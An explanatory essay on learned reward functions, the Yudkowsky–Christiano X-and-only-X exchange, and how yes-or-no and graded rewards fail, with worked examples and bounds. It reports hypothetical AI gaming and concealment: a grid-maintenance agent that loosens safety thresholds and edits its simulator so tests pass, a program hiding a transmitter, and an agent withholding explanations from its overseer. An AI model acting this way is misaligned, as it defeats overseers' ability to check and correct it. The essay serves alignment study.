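# The X-and-only-X requirement for learned reward functions: yes-or-no classifiers and graded scores

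## Learned rewards, classifiers and regression

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it gets high numbers more often. The rule can be a line of code for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from a machine, so developers often learn the rule from human judgments. The learned rule can be wrong in some cases, and training raises the number in those cases as well as in the ones where the rule is right.

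Under the X-and-only-X requirement, a learned reward should favour the thing people want, X, and nothing else. The name comes from an exchange between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, in which a Rubik's Cube was the example. How hard the requirement is to meet may depend on whether the reward is a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score.

### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

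A reward function for chess is easy to specify. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, assigns 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to all others, which is a complete specification if draws are ignored. The queen needs no separate reward, because it matters only as far as it helps a player win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as hard cases. The reward there must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define "clean" in terms of them. A rough proxy, such as a count of the objects left on the table, is easy to write, but a robot can score perfectly on it by pushing everything onto the floor.

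Even a carefully designed reward formula can fail to capture what its designer wants. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) wanted a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their reward had three terms: a bonus for speed along a target circle, a penalty for leaving the plane of that circle, and a penalty for jittery commands. The formula's designer then made 1,000 judgments about which of two short simulated flights was better. Excluding ties, the formula agreed with the designer on 60.7% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The result comes from one annotator and one manoeuvre. Merk and colleagues also acknowledge that a viewer cannot see energy use or rotation rates, so the formula may have captured real differences that the designer could not see. They still attribute the disagreement to the formula, and a system trained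 on the designer's choices flew the loop on a real drone.

Learning a reward is useful only if judging whether a task was done well is easier than doing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this as an assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and also assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. They give yes-or-no questions as a case where the first assumption fails, since checking a bare answer is as hard as finding it unless the system supplies an explanation that a person can check.

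### The reward-learning loop

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system being trained uses to choose its outputs or actions. The base policy is the policy before any training on the learned reward.

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop as three parallel processes. The policy acts in its environment and produces recordings of its behaviour. People compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, is trained to fit all the judgments collected so far, and the policy is trained to increase the reward this model predicts. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model covered the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward function by hand.

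Chatbots go through much the same steps in sequence. In the standard recipe, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between its answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy for the true objective, and a proxy can be wrong even when the judges do their job well. Christiano and colleagues tried the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the trained policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. According to Van Roy, the judges preferred clips that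 showed progress towards the key, and the fitted reward came out high for being on the ladder. Reaching the key was the intended value, meaning what the people concerned wanted.

### One set of judgments, two kinds of model

A classifier learns from labels that name a category, here "good" and "not good", and its output is a verdict or the probability of one. A regression model learns from labels that are quantities, and its output is a quantity. The same judgments can feed either. Suppose a person looks at four tables that a robot has cleaned and scores each from 0 to 10. Anyone who would rather have categories can call every table with 6 or more good. With invented outputs for the two models, the result might look like this:

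| Table | Person's score | Regression output | Squared error | Label | Classifier's probability of "good" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | good | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 7 | 7.5 | 0.25 | good | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| C | 4 | 6.0 | 4.00 | not good | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| D | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | not good | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and fitting a model means making the total loss on the labelled examples small. Regression usually uses the squared error, the difference between prediction and label multiplied by itself, so that being two points out costs four times as much as being one point out. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as the model's surprise at the true label: it is close to zero when the model had given that label a high probability, and it grows as the probability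 shrinks. For a label y of 1 or 0 and a predicted probability p of "good", the formula is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Table C was not good, and the classifier had given "not good" a probability of 0.30, so the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20 (all logarithms here are natural). *Cooper* (2025) fits a reward model with this formula. The model takes a question, a reference answer and a language model's attempt, and outputs the probability that the attempt is correct.

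Converting scores to categories loses information about how good each table is. Tables A and B were two points apart and now have the same label. The classifier's outputs of 0.95 and 0.60 do not recover that difference, because they express how likely each table is to be good enough, not how good it is.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) directly compares classification and regression for models that grade each step of mathematical reasoning. On a dataset with three labels (good, neutral and bad), regression beat classification on every benchmark. However, the experiment merged the neutral steps with the good ones to give the classifier two categories, so the classifier learned from coarser labels than the regression model did. On a second dataset, which had only two labels, the two methods performed almost equally well, with classification slightly ahead. Regression's advantage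 in this experiment seems to have come almost entirely from the finer labels rather than from the loss.

A probability becomes a yes-or-no label only when someone sets a threshold. At 0.5, the classifier in the table accepts A, B and C. These form its accepted set, which is everything it labels good, rightly or wrongly. Table C is a false positive, a bad outcome that the classifier accepts. A false negative is a good outcome that it rejects. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would exclude table C but make table B a false negative. No threshold sorts all four tables correctly, because C is bad but has a higher probability than B, which is good. The regression model is also wrong about table C, but its error is a matter of degree, with a score two points too high.

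### Best-of-N and KL divergence

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This requires no further training, whereas reinforcement learning changes the network itself over many rounds. Both methods produce outputs with different probabilities from those of the base policy, and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how different. It is the average, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities haven't changed.

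Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the smallest possible case. A base policy has two outputs, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, each with probability one half. Under best-of-2 the bad output survives only if both draws are bad, so its probability falls to 0.25 and that of the good one rises to 0.75. The KL divergence is then

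0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13.

With ten draws, the bad output has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the divergence is about 0.69. More draws can't raise the divergence above log 2, or about 0.693, which is its value when the policy always produces the good output.

Researchers had commonly calculated the KL divergence of best-of-N with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.40 for ten draws and grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when every output is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, which is plausible for long texts. It can be far too high when there are few possible outputs.

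Reinforcement learning usually uses the same quantity as a penalty. The policy is trained to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy, where developers choose β. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less freedom to increase the reward. Developers add the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the learned reward past the point where the intended value stops rising or begins to fall.

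### What people are asked, what fits the model, what the policy is paid

The phrase "using a classifier as the reward" conflates three decisions that developers can make separately. They decide what to ask people for (a yes or no, a score, a choice between two clips, or a demonstration), which loss to use to fit the model to the answers, and what number to give the policy as its reward for each output.

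The loss used to train a reward model doesn't determine whether the reward is yes-or-no or graded. Christiano and colleagues trained theirs on human comparisons with a cross-entropy loss, and the reward was a real number with no fixed top or bottom. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) accurately calls the loss in the standard chatbot recipe a "binary classification loss", but the reward in that recipe is graded. Cross-entropy can even fit quantities directly. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that choose actions by predicting how much reward will follow, and found that cross-entropy losses can outperform squared error there, at least in the linear setting they tested. Regression can also be used to produce a yes-or-no reward. A developer could ask for scores from 0 to 10, fit them by regression, and classify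 only at the last step, giving the policy a reward of 1 when the predicted score is at least 6 and 0 otherwise.

In one robotics example, the reward values determined the robot's behaviour. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes systems where a user provides examples of success, a classifier learns to distinguish them from the states the robot has visited so far, and the robot receives the classifier's probability of success as its reward. In a simulated maze, an ordinary classifier gave nearly zero reward to every visited state, so the robot had nothing to guide it. Smoothing the classifier made the reward rise gradually towards the goal, but it also rose on the wrong side of the last wall, which was close to the goal in a straight line, and the robot stayed there. The user's examples and the classification question were the same in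 both versions.

Of the three decisions, the choice of reward value matters most, because the labels and loss affect the policy only through that value. A reward is therefore yes-or-no if it is 1 for "good" and 0 for "not good", and graded if it is a real number for how good something is, regardless of the labels and loss used. Present-day language models are trained with both kinds. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose recipe Lambert describes in detail, combined automatic correctness checks on reasoning problems with reward models fitted to human preferences.

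If we threshold the classifier's output at 0.5 and use the result as the reward, the robot gets the same reward for table C as for table A. The regression model gives it 6 for table C, when the correct reward was 4, and 8.5 for table A. Both rewards are wrong about table C, and in training the robot will encounter many more than these four tables, including kinds that no person ever scored. Must the reward capture everything people want and nothing else before it is safe to train on, and is the answer the same for a yes-or-no classifier as for a graded score?

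## Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky named the problem in 2018, in a long critique of Christiano's plan for training powerful AI systems safely. The plan starts with a weak system that imitates a person. Many copies of it work together on questions that no single copy could answer, developers train a new system to imitate the whole group, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky doubted that the plan would work, but he liked its reliance on imitation, which would avoid a difficulty he expected from ordinary reinforcement learning. He had not yet written up that difficulty, so he sketched it in a few paragraphs, with Christiano's comments between them.

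### The Rubik's Cube program

Suppose developers ask an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Solving the cube is X, which is easy to check. The developers run the program on scrambled cubes, record whether it solves them and in how many moves, and train the system on the average result. The resulting program solves cubes, but it also uses the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. Memory circuits give off faint radio waves as they switch, so a program can in principle use them as a transmitter. The signal is a hidden Y, an unwanted property of the output that the check for X does not detect.

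Two programs could make the same moves on every cube even if only one of them contained the transmitter. Any reward calculated from the moves would be the same for both, so training would not favour the one without it. Testing on more cubes or setting a stricter limit on moves would not change this. The developers want a program that "was optimized for X and only X", in Yudkowsky's words, and he thought that nobody could write a simple formula for that, as one can for solving the cube.

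His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can check whether an output does X, and can use the check as a reward.
2. They cannot check that an output is free of every possible Y.
3. Training favours only what the reward pays for.
4. Therefore a team that is content with any system that does X can start training at once, while a team that wants X and nothing else has new problems to solve first.

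Yudkowsky counted those problems among several added difficulties of making AI safe. He did not think they were unsolvable, but he thought the difficulties together would very plausibly add two years to development, and he worried that a less careful team would finish first.

### Do the premises hold?

Yudkowsky assumes that X can be checked, which is unusually easy for the cube. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, far too many to test, but a random sample gives a good estimate of how often the program succeeds. Most tasks have no such test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading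 crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The check for X has failed here before anyone looks for a hidden Y. Yudkowsky's assumption is safe for puzzles, games and mathematics with known answers, but elsewhere developers may be unable to check even X.

Marklund and colleagues also support the claim that nobody can rule out every Y. They note that a developer can usually patch a reward against a particular failure after finding it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. They treat the reward as a message about what the designer wants and count the bits it has to carry. Under their conditions, a safe reward needs prohibitively many bits. The result covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, and a system that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its reward.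 In their model, a system that acts at random is harmless, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. Limiting a system's abilities by the right amount even produces valuable outcomes. How much an unlisted Y matters therefore depends on how well the system can search for ways to raise its reward.

Developers can also rule out many Ys at once by restricting the output. They could ask for the moves that solve one given cube instead of a program. Twenty moves are always enough, and a list of twenty moves cannot operate a radio. The choice between two solutions could still carry a coded message, but the list allows far fewer Ys than a program of any length. Restricting the output gets harder as the task gets more ambitious, because people would want a powerful system for long programs and plans whose form they could not specify beforehand. Human inspection is a weak substitute. *Worst-case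 thinking in AI alignment* describes a team of ten smart people searching a misaligned system's proposed actions for hidden traps, with the expected result that the system finds something bad that they miss.

Training favours only what raises the reward, nearly by definition, but this doesn't explain why a Y would be there at all. A phone transmitter is intricate, and a policy that almost never writes one won't start just because the reward doesn't depend on it. Selecting outputs for X alone can raise the share that contain Y, but only up to a limit that depends on how rare X was before selection. In the electricity example, the reward causes Y, because loosened thresholds improve the score. In the cube example, a phone signal doesn't improve the score, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his sketch where it comes from.

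Christiano gives a cause in his first comment. In his terms, reinforcement learning produces an agent optimised only for X, but optimising for X "is liable to produce a Y-optimizer". Training might settle on a system that pursues some other goal, Y, and solves cubes because doing so was rewarded. The training then optimises the system's behaviour for X, while the system itself optimises it for Y. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky gave natural selection as a precedent, since it selected for reproductive success but produced people who want many other things. If Christiano is right, the argument needs an extra premise, that training for X produces systems with aims of their own. Neither man estimated in the exchange how often that happens.

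Whether the unsafe system is easier to build depends on how much extra work safety takes. Christiano compared this work to writing a cryptography library that can run at any level of security. The library takes time to get right, but afterwards its users only have to raise the security setting as computers get faster. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI alignment is this kind of task, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it is not. Both men expected safety to take extra work, but they disagreed about whether that work keeps growing as the system becomes more powerful.

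### Informed oversight

Christiano proposed two steps for dealing with hidden Ys and called both hard. First, a smarter system would oversee the one in training and detect when an action had been optimised for an undesirable Y. Second, developers would look for situations in which the trained system was especially likely to do harm, or for proof that no such situations existed.

He called the overseer's task informed oversight. Taylor et al. (2016) had already listed it, along with robust human imitation, among eight topics for alignment research. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a formal version. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. When A produces an action y, B gives it a reward B(y), and B wants the reward to make A maximise U as well as it can, where U is the function that measures what B really wants. If B(y) is an efficient estimate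 of U(y) relative to A, then from A's point of view maximising the reward is the same as maximising U. Roughly, the estimate is efficient if A has no information that would help it predict where B's estimates are too high. If A has such information, it can get more reward by choosing the actions that B overrates.

An overseer that is smarter than A may still lack that information. In one early example, an overseer wants to train a system to make original art. If the system copies an obscure painting, it has the information that the picture is a copy, but the overseer sees only the picture, and greater intelligence does not make up for never having seen the original. Similarly, someone who reads the code of the program with the transmitter may notice the odd pattern of memory use without knowing what it is for.

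The obvious remedy is to give the overseer whatever information A has. Christiano suggested that the weaker agent could share weights, the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network, with a second agent that generates explanations. One difficulty, which *Informed oversight* acknowledges, is that B then has to understand something about how A's thinking is organised. Another is that training also shapes the explanations. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers an agent whose reward is the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. When a good explanation would lower the evaluation, the agent can lose more by giving it than it gains for being informative, so it would have an incentive to leave out something like the phone signal.

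*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) returns to the problem in a different setting. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has the information that the cameras are false, since it needed this to predict the recordings, and the open problem is how to get the model to report it. A Y can appear here without anything going wrong inside the system, because the algorithm searches for good-looking recordings and tampering produces them.

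### Looking for the worst case

Even a good overseer can judge only what it is shown. A cube program could send its signal only when it meets one particular scramble, and trying every position at a million tests a second would take about 1.4 million years. Christiano meant his second step to address failures like this. In an essay of the same year, he described three families of techniques and wrote that the difficulty of the worst case was among the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible.

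Adversarial training uses a second system to search for inputs on which the first behaves catastrophically, and then trains the first on those inputs. Some failures always remain. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2 to the power N seconds. The tenth then takes 17 minutes and the fortieth about 35,000 years, while a system in use will meet far more inputs than any training procedure can try. In verification, researchers look for a proof that no input causes bad behaviour, which requires an exact statement of what counts as bad. That statement is close to what developers lacked when they decided to learn the reward, and another researcher who commented on the essay thought this ruled out verification unless it was combined with other methods.

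The third family, transparency, means looking inside the network. Christiano was more hopeful about it. He argued that a part of the network that never did anything during training cannot have become intelligent, so a system that uses its intelligence to do harm has to draw on parts that were active in training, where researchers can study them on real examples. This argument applies only to failures of that kind. He also warned against training a network repeatedly on the problems that transparency tools reveal, because this might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

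By 2026 some of this had been worked out mathematically, but most of it was still a plan. That year a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his co-authors had written about latent knowledge, described the state of its work, speaking only for himself. ARC wants to use a network's structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to turn up in a test, and then to train the network until the estimate is acceptably low. Its main achievement is an algorithm for simple networks with random weights and random inputs, which estimates a network's average output more efficiently than running the network on many samples and averaging the results. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

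Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the same researcher reports that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving trained networks. ARC had also spent little time on real-world inputs. The part of its programme closest to Yudkowsky's problem is a tool for telling whether an output looks good "for the right reasons", but nobody had turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC found its answers to most of the open questions much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but was unsure whether critics would find them more comforting. ARC is only one group, and its standard is unusually demanding. It wants an estimate that holds up even against a network that training has shaped to deceive, and by that standard informed oversight was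 still far from solved.

ARC's plan also involves watching the network while it trains, because people may have to observe the optimisation to learn that a program was optimised for solving cubes and nothing else. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power learns more from reading the code than from running it. If training could scramble a network's weights in the same way, inspecting the finished network would, in the worst case, reveal no more than running it.

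### Imitation as a way round the problem

A system that imitates a person exactly has whatever properties the person has and no others. If a trustworthy programmer would write a cube solver with no transmitter, so would the imitation, and nobody needs to list the Ys to exclude. Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would therefore bypass the whole problem, and Christiano agreed. Marklund and colleagues make a similar distinction between rewards for outcomes and objectives that evaluate the actions themselves, such as imitation. However, imitation can't teach a system to do something no person knows how to do, such as curing cancer, whereas developers can reward a system for finding a cure without knowing how to find one themselves.

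Exact imitation is also hard. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is harder to build a Go program that plays so much like the old master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than to build one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. A system that could imitate a human exactly would therefore already have to be extremely capable, and developers would need some other way to make it safe.

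If the imitation is inexact, everything depends on the kind of inexactness. Yudkowsky went through three cases. Suppose developers know for certain that their system behaves exactly like Christiano, except that it is five IQ points less intelligent. They still have a good guarantee, since a slightly duller Christiano doesn't hide transmitters in programs either. Now suppose that they know only that its outputs are numerically close to his. A program of 10,000 characters can match the original in 9,900 of them and have a transmitter in the other hundred, and Yudkowsky expected a clever adversary to break this guarantee quickly. Finally, suppose the system passes a Turing test, so that no human judge can tell it from a person. That excludes the Ys a judge would notice and leaves all the rest, which are the ones that caused the problem. (A classifier can take the judge's place, with a reward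 for outputs that it mistakes for human ones, and its blind spots then matter in the same way.)

One reader of the exchange objected that this conflates bad plans disguised as good ones with imperfections that nobody happens to detect. If the person would never disguise a bad plan, an imitation that does so has made a gross error, which a high-fidelity copy should not make. The objection has some force, but it assumes that fidelity means getting the person's character right. Yudkowsky's three cases show that a system can be close to a person by some other measure and still get their character wrong.

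Christiano hoped to train imitations that make many mistakes but do not use their intelligence to pursue a Y, so his plan did not rely on exact imitation. Oversight would have to establish that the imitations pursue no Y. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) examines one way to combine imitation with oversight. A person answers questions with the help of a model M, and developers train M to imitate the answers that the person and M give together. The person, again with M's help, periodically inspects M during training for signs of deception. This overseer is always at least as strong as the system M is learning to imitate, but M may find a more compact way to do the same work and end up stronger. Hubinger thinks even a stronger overseer could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. He suggests checking instead that M chooses its outputs by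 a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a person would answer, and not by their consequences. This is a simpler property to look for, and it would rule out deception.

### Squiggles in what a system learns

In the later discussion, Yudkowsky argued that Christiano kept reasoning as if training for X produced X. He expected training to produce something that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles". He compared these to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary but that a trained network gets badly wrong. He thought no realistic increase in computing power would remove them. The squiggles might do little harm on typical inputs, but a system that optimises hard produces unusual ones, because almost anything that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random output.

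Christiano replied that he didn't know what a squiggle was beyond the familiar fact that models do badly on data unlike their training data. When a system starts to generate strange inputs, developers can train on them, and repeat this as the inputs change. He guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to get every altered image right than to get most right, but that with enough of both, training on adversarial examples would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

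Retraining fails if a single error is catastrophic, and Christiano acknowledged this as the harder problem. He did not think solving it required an exact match to what people want, because the system only has to avoid failures that nobody could recover from and can stay very far from anything that resembles one. Another participant doubted that avoiding these failures could be kept separate from the rest of the task. A system used for something as large as preventing nuclear war makes many connected decisions, and errors that all lean the same way can add up to a catastrophe even if none of them looks catastrophic by itself. Keeping a wide margin seems most credible where irreversible harm is easy to recognise and the task never requires going near it, as with a cube solver. Probably neither condition holds for a system in charge of a national defence.

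Yudkowsky's point applies to both reward models and policies, because developers train both. A squiggle in a learned classifier can be a false positive, and a policy that searches for high reward may find it. In that case the reward itself favours the wrong thing, whereas the cube program's transmitter had a different source.

### Where an output came from and what a reward covers

People use "X and only X" for two different requirements. The first is that whatever produced an output was aiming at X and nothing else. The second is that a reward favours everything people want and nothing they don't. Yudkowsky writes about the first. He wanted to know whether the program had been optimised for anything besides X, and he valued imitation because it would answer that question.

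A system can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose the reward for the cube program includes a perfect radio detector, so that it covers exactly what the developers want. Training could still produce a system that has some other aim but behaves well as long as the detector is running. Hubinger distinguishes the same two concerns as outer alignment (whether people would like a system that really pursued the training objective) and inner alignment (whether training produces such a system). Conversely, an honest programmer whose work has to pass the crude test of solved cubes and counted moves will write a program with no transmitter, although the test would have accepted a program with one.

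The reader who defended high-fidelity imitation also compared classifiers with regression models by what their rewards cover. X-and-only-X seemed to this reader to be a problem for a classifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1, but less of one for a regression model whose score describes everything people value. People don't want the phone signal, so an accurate model would give it a negative score, and the system would learn to avoid it. The reader admitted that such accuracy was a huge amount to ask, but thought it called for better predictive models rather than solutions to new basic problems.

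This argument assumes that the regression model receives information about the signal. If it receives only the moves, it gives the same score to the programs with and without the transmitter, just as a classifier would. The argument also changes both the type of output and the criterion, since the classifier evaluates a single task while the regression model evaluates everything people care about. A classifier that could detect the signal and accepted only programs that were good all things considered would also reject the program with the transmitter.

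## What "all and only" means for a set and for a score

To compare a yes-or-no reward with a graded one fairly, we must keep what people want the same and change only the form of the output. Suppose a household robot has five possible plans for tidying a room with a vase in it. People care about the room's tidiness, t, and about the vase, so the intended value u of a plan is t, minus 20 if the vase breaks.

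| Plan | Tidiness t | Vase | Intended value u | Good (u at least 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | intact | 7 | yes |
| B | 8 | intact | 8 | yes |
| C | 9 | broken | −11 | no |
| D | 10 | broken | −10 | no |
| E | 5 | intact | 5 | no |

The good set V therefore contains A and B.

### The requirement for each form

For a yes-or-no reward, "all" means no false negatives and "only" means no false positives. Both hold exactly when the accepted set equals V. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since a classifier that accepts everything has no false negatives and one that rejects everything has no false positives.

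A graded reward r meets the requirement if, for some positive number a and some number b,

r(x) = a·u(x) + b for every outcome x.

The values of a and b don't matter, because training favours one policy over another by comparing their rewards. If every reward doubles or rises by 5, the policy with the higher average still has the higher average. (Developers who use a KL penalty would have to double β as well to keep the same balance.)

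A score that gets only the order of outcomes right is enough for a system that picks one outcome and gets it for certain, but not when a plan can turn out in more than one way. Suppose B gets a score of 100 and every other plan gets its correct value. The order is still right, but a coin toss between B and E has an average reward of 52.5, compared with 7 for plan A. Training would favour the coin toss, although its intended value is only 6.5.

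An even weaker requirement is that the best outcome gets the highest score, regardless of how the other outcomes are ranked. This works as long as plan B is available and the system finds it. If someone locks the cupboard the robot needs for plan B, and D has the second-highest score, the robot carries out D and breaks the vase.

### Why overrating costs more than underrating

No learned reward will match the intended value exactly, so it helps to know what each kind of error can cost. Let x\* be the outcome with the highest intended value among those the system can reach, and let x̂ be the reachable outcome with the highest reward. Assume that the reward overrates no reachable outcome by more than ε, and that it underrates x\* by at most δ:

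r(x) ≤ u(x) + ε for every reachable x, and r(x\*) ≥ u(x\*) − δ.

Then

u(x̂) ≥ r(x̂) − ε ≥ r(x\*) − ε ≥ u(x\*) − δ − ε.

The first inequality holds because the reward for x̂ is too high by at most ε, the second because x̂ has the highest reward, and the third because the reward for x\* is too low by at most δ. A system that maximises r therefore does at most ε + δ worse than the best it could have done. So "only" has to hold approximately everywhere the system can reach, while "all" has to hold approximately at just one good outcome, and the rewards for all other outcomes can be too low by any amount.

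In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a more general version, in which the outcome that isn't underrated doesn't have to be the best one. For example, if a score gave plan B −100 and every other plan its correct value, the robot would choose A and lose only 1. They also prove that the bound is tight, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

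They study learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience. Many recordings of a nearly ideal policy will give an accurate estimate of that policy's value, which satisfies the "all" requirement. But they do little to correct the estimates for other policies, and a single large overestimate among those can ruin the result. Buckman and colleagues expect this to be the usual case in practice, because there are far more policies than data and most policies are bad.

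To fix this, they subtract from each estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. At full strength, the penalty removes the term for the worst overestimate from their guarantee, which holds with high probability, but the uncertainty about the good policy then counts twice. They deliberately accept more underrating to reduce overrating, which helps when the data cover at least one good policy well.

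The yes-or-no case is the same bound with every value equal to 0 or 1. Let u be 1 for outcomes in V and 0 for the rest, and let r be 1 for accepted outcomes and 0 for the rest. A false positive is an overestimate of 1, and a false negative is an underestimate of 1. If the system can reach at least one good outcome that the classifier accepts, and no false positives, ε and δ are both 0 and the system loses nothing. A classifier that accepted only plan B would therefore be safe to maximise, even though it rejects plan A. But if the system can reach even one false positive, ε is 1, and the bound allows it to lose everything. The bound is the same whether the system can reach one false positive or a million, although the number may greatly affect which outcome the system finds.

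For a graded reward, the condition "everywhere the system can reach" is slightly stronger than the proof needs. The system can only choose an outcome with at least as much reward as x\*, so overrating an outcome doesn't affect the final choice if its score stays below that. If a plan worth −50 gets a score of −10, the score is 40 points too high, but the robot still prefers plan B at 8. A participant in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* described much the same exception while discussing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. The participant argued that a reward model can be a little off without running into the law if it is approximately right everywhere, and that it can be further off where both the model's score and the true value are very low.

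The other participant was not convinced that approximation was harmless. At 20, they had set themselves a daily target of pages to read, and had drifted towards lighter books because they were quicker to read. Light books are familiar to readers, so it seemed odd to call this a failure in unfamiliar territory. The example is still compatible with the bound, because page count greatly overrated light books and those books were available from the first day. Large overestimates may be more common in unfamiliar cases, but they do the same damage in familiar ones.

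### All good outcomes and everything people value

"All" can also refer to the things people value. A reward can cover all the good outcomes without covering all the values that make them good. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest full description. According to its preface, a superintelligent machine would have no trouble understanding human values, and the difficulty is how much one would have to specify to give the machine those values.

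When a good outcome has to meet several conditions, V is the overlap of several sets, one for each condition. Leaving out a condition can only make the overlap larger, so every good outcome stays in the accepted set and some bad ones join it. Failing to include everything people value therefore produces false positives, which violate the "only" requirement.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a machine that learns to make burritos. If none of the bad examples was poisoned, the simplest rule that fits the examples doesn't exclude poison, so it accepts every wholesome burrito and many lethal ones. Adding an example with one toxin may not help the machine reject burritos with other toxins. The entry proposes looking for a simple rule that accepts as few things as possible, and one reader translated this into a loss that weights the false positive rate a hundred times as heavily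 as the false negative rate. The one-sided bound supports accepting more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, as long as the rule still accepts at least one good burrito that the machine can make.

Leaving out a condition has the opposite effect when an outcome only has to meet one of several. If a good present is either a book or a record, a classifier that leaves out records rejects some good presents but accepts no bad ones. This is a much less harmful mistake. But what people want from a robot in their home mostly consists of conditions that must all hold, such as the room being tidy, the vase being intact, and nobody having tripped over the robot.

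For the five plans, a classifier that ignores the vase accepts everything with a tidiness of at least 7, namely A, B, C and D. It has no false negatives and two false positives. If the robot picks one of the accepted plans at random, the average intended value is

(7 + 8 − 11 − 10) / 4 = −1.5.

Suppose the score ignores the vase, so r = t. It is highest for D, so the robot breaks the vase for certain and gets an intended value of −10. The score is right about B and overrates D by 20, so δ is 0 and ε is 20 in the bound. The actual loss is 18, the difference between 8 and −10.

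The classifier did better here only because half of its accepted plans happened to leave the vase alone and the robot chose among them at random. With 49 plans like C and 49 like D alongside A and B, the average would fall to about −10. Still, the example shows that the same missing value affects the score and the classifier differently. Under the score, the robot chooses the tidiest plan, which breaks the vase as a side effect, while under the classifier it has no reason to prefer either B or D over the other.

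Repairing the classifier takes one more condition, that the vase is intact, while repairing the score takes a penalty for breaking it. The penalty doesn't have to be accurate to put B ahead of D. Any number above 2 does that, so a developer who guessed 5 instead of 20 would still get the best plan. Accuracy matters more if the robot can choose plans that break the vase but make the room much tidier. Suppose plan F breaks the vase and achieves a tidiness of 14. With a penalty of 5, it scores 9 and beats B, although its intended value is −6. The repaired classifier rejects F, along with every other plan that breaks the vase, however tidy the room is. It would even reject one with a tidiness of 40, which has an intended value of 20 and would be the best plan of all.

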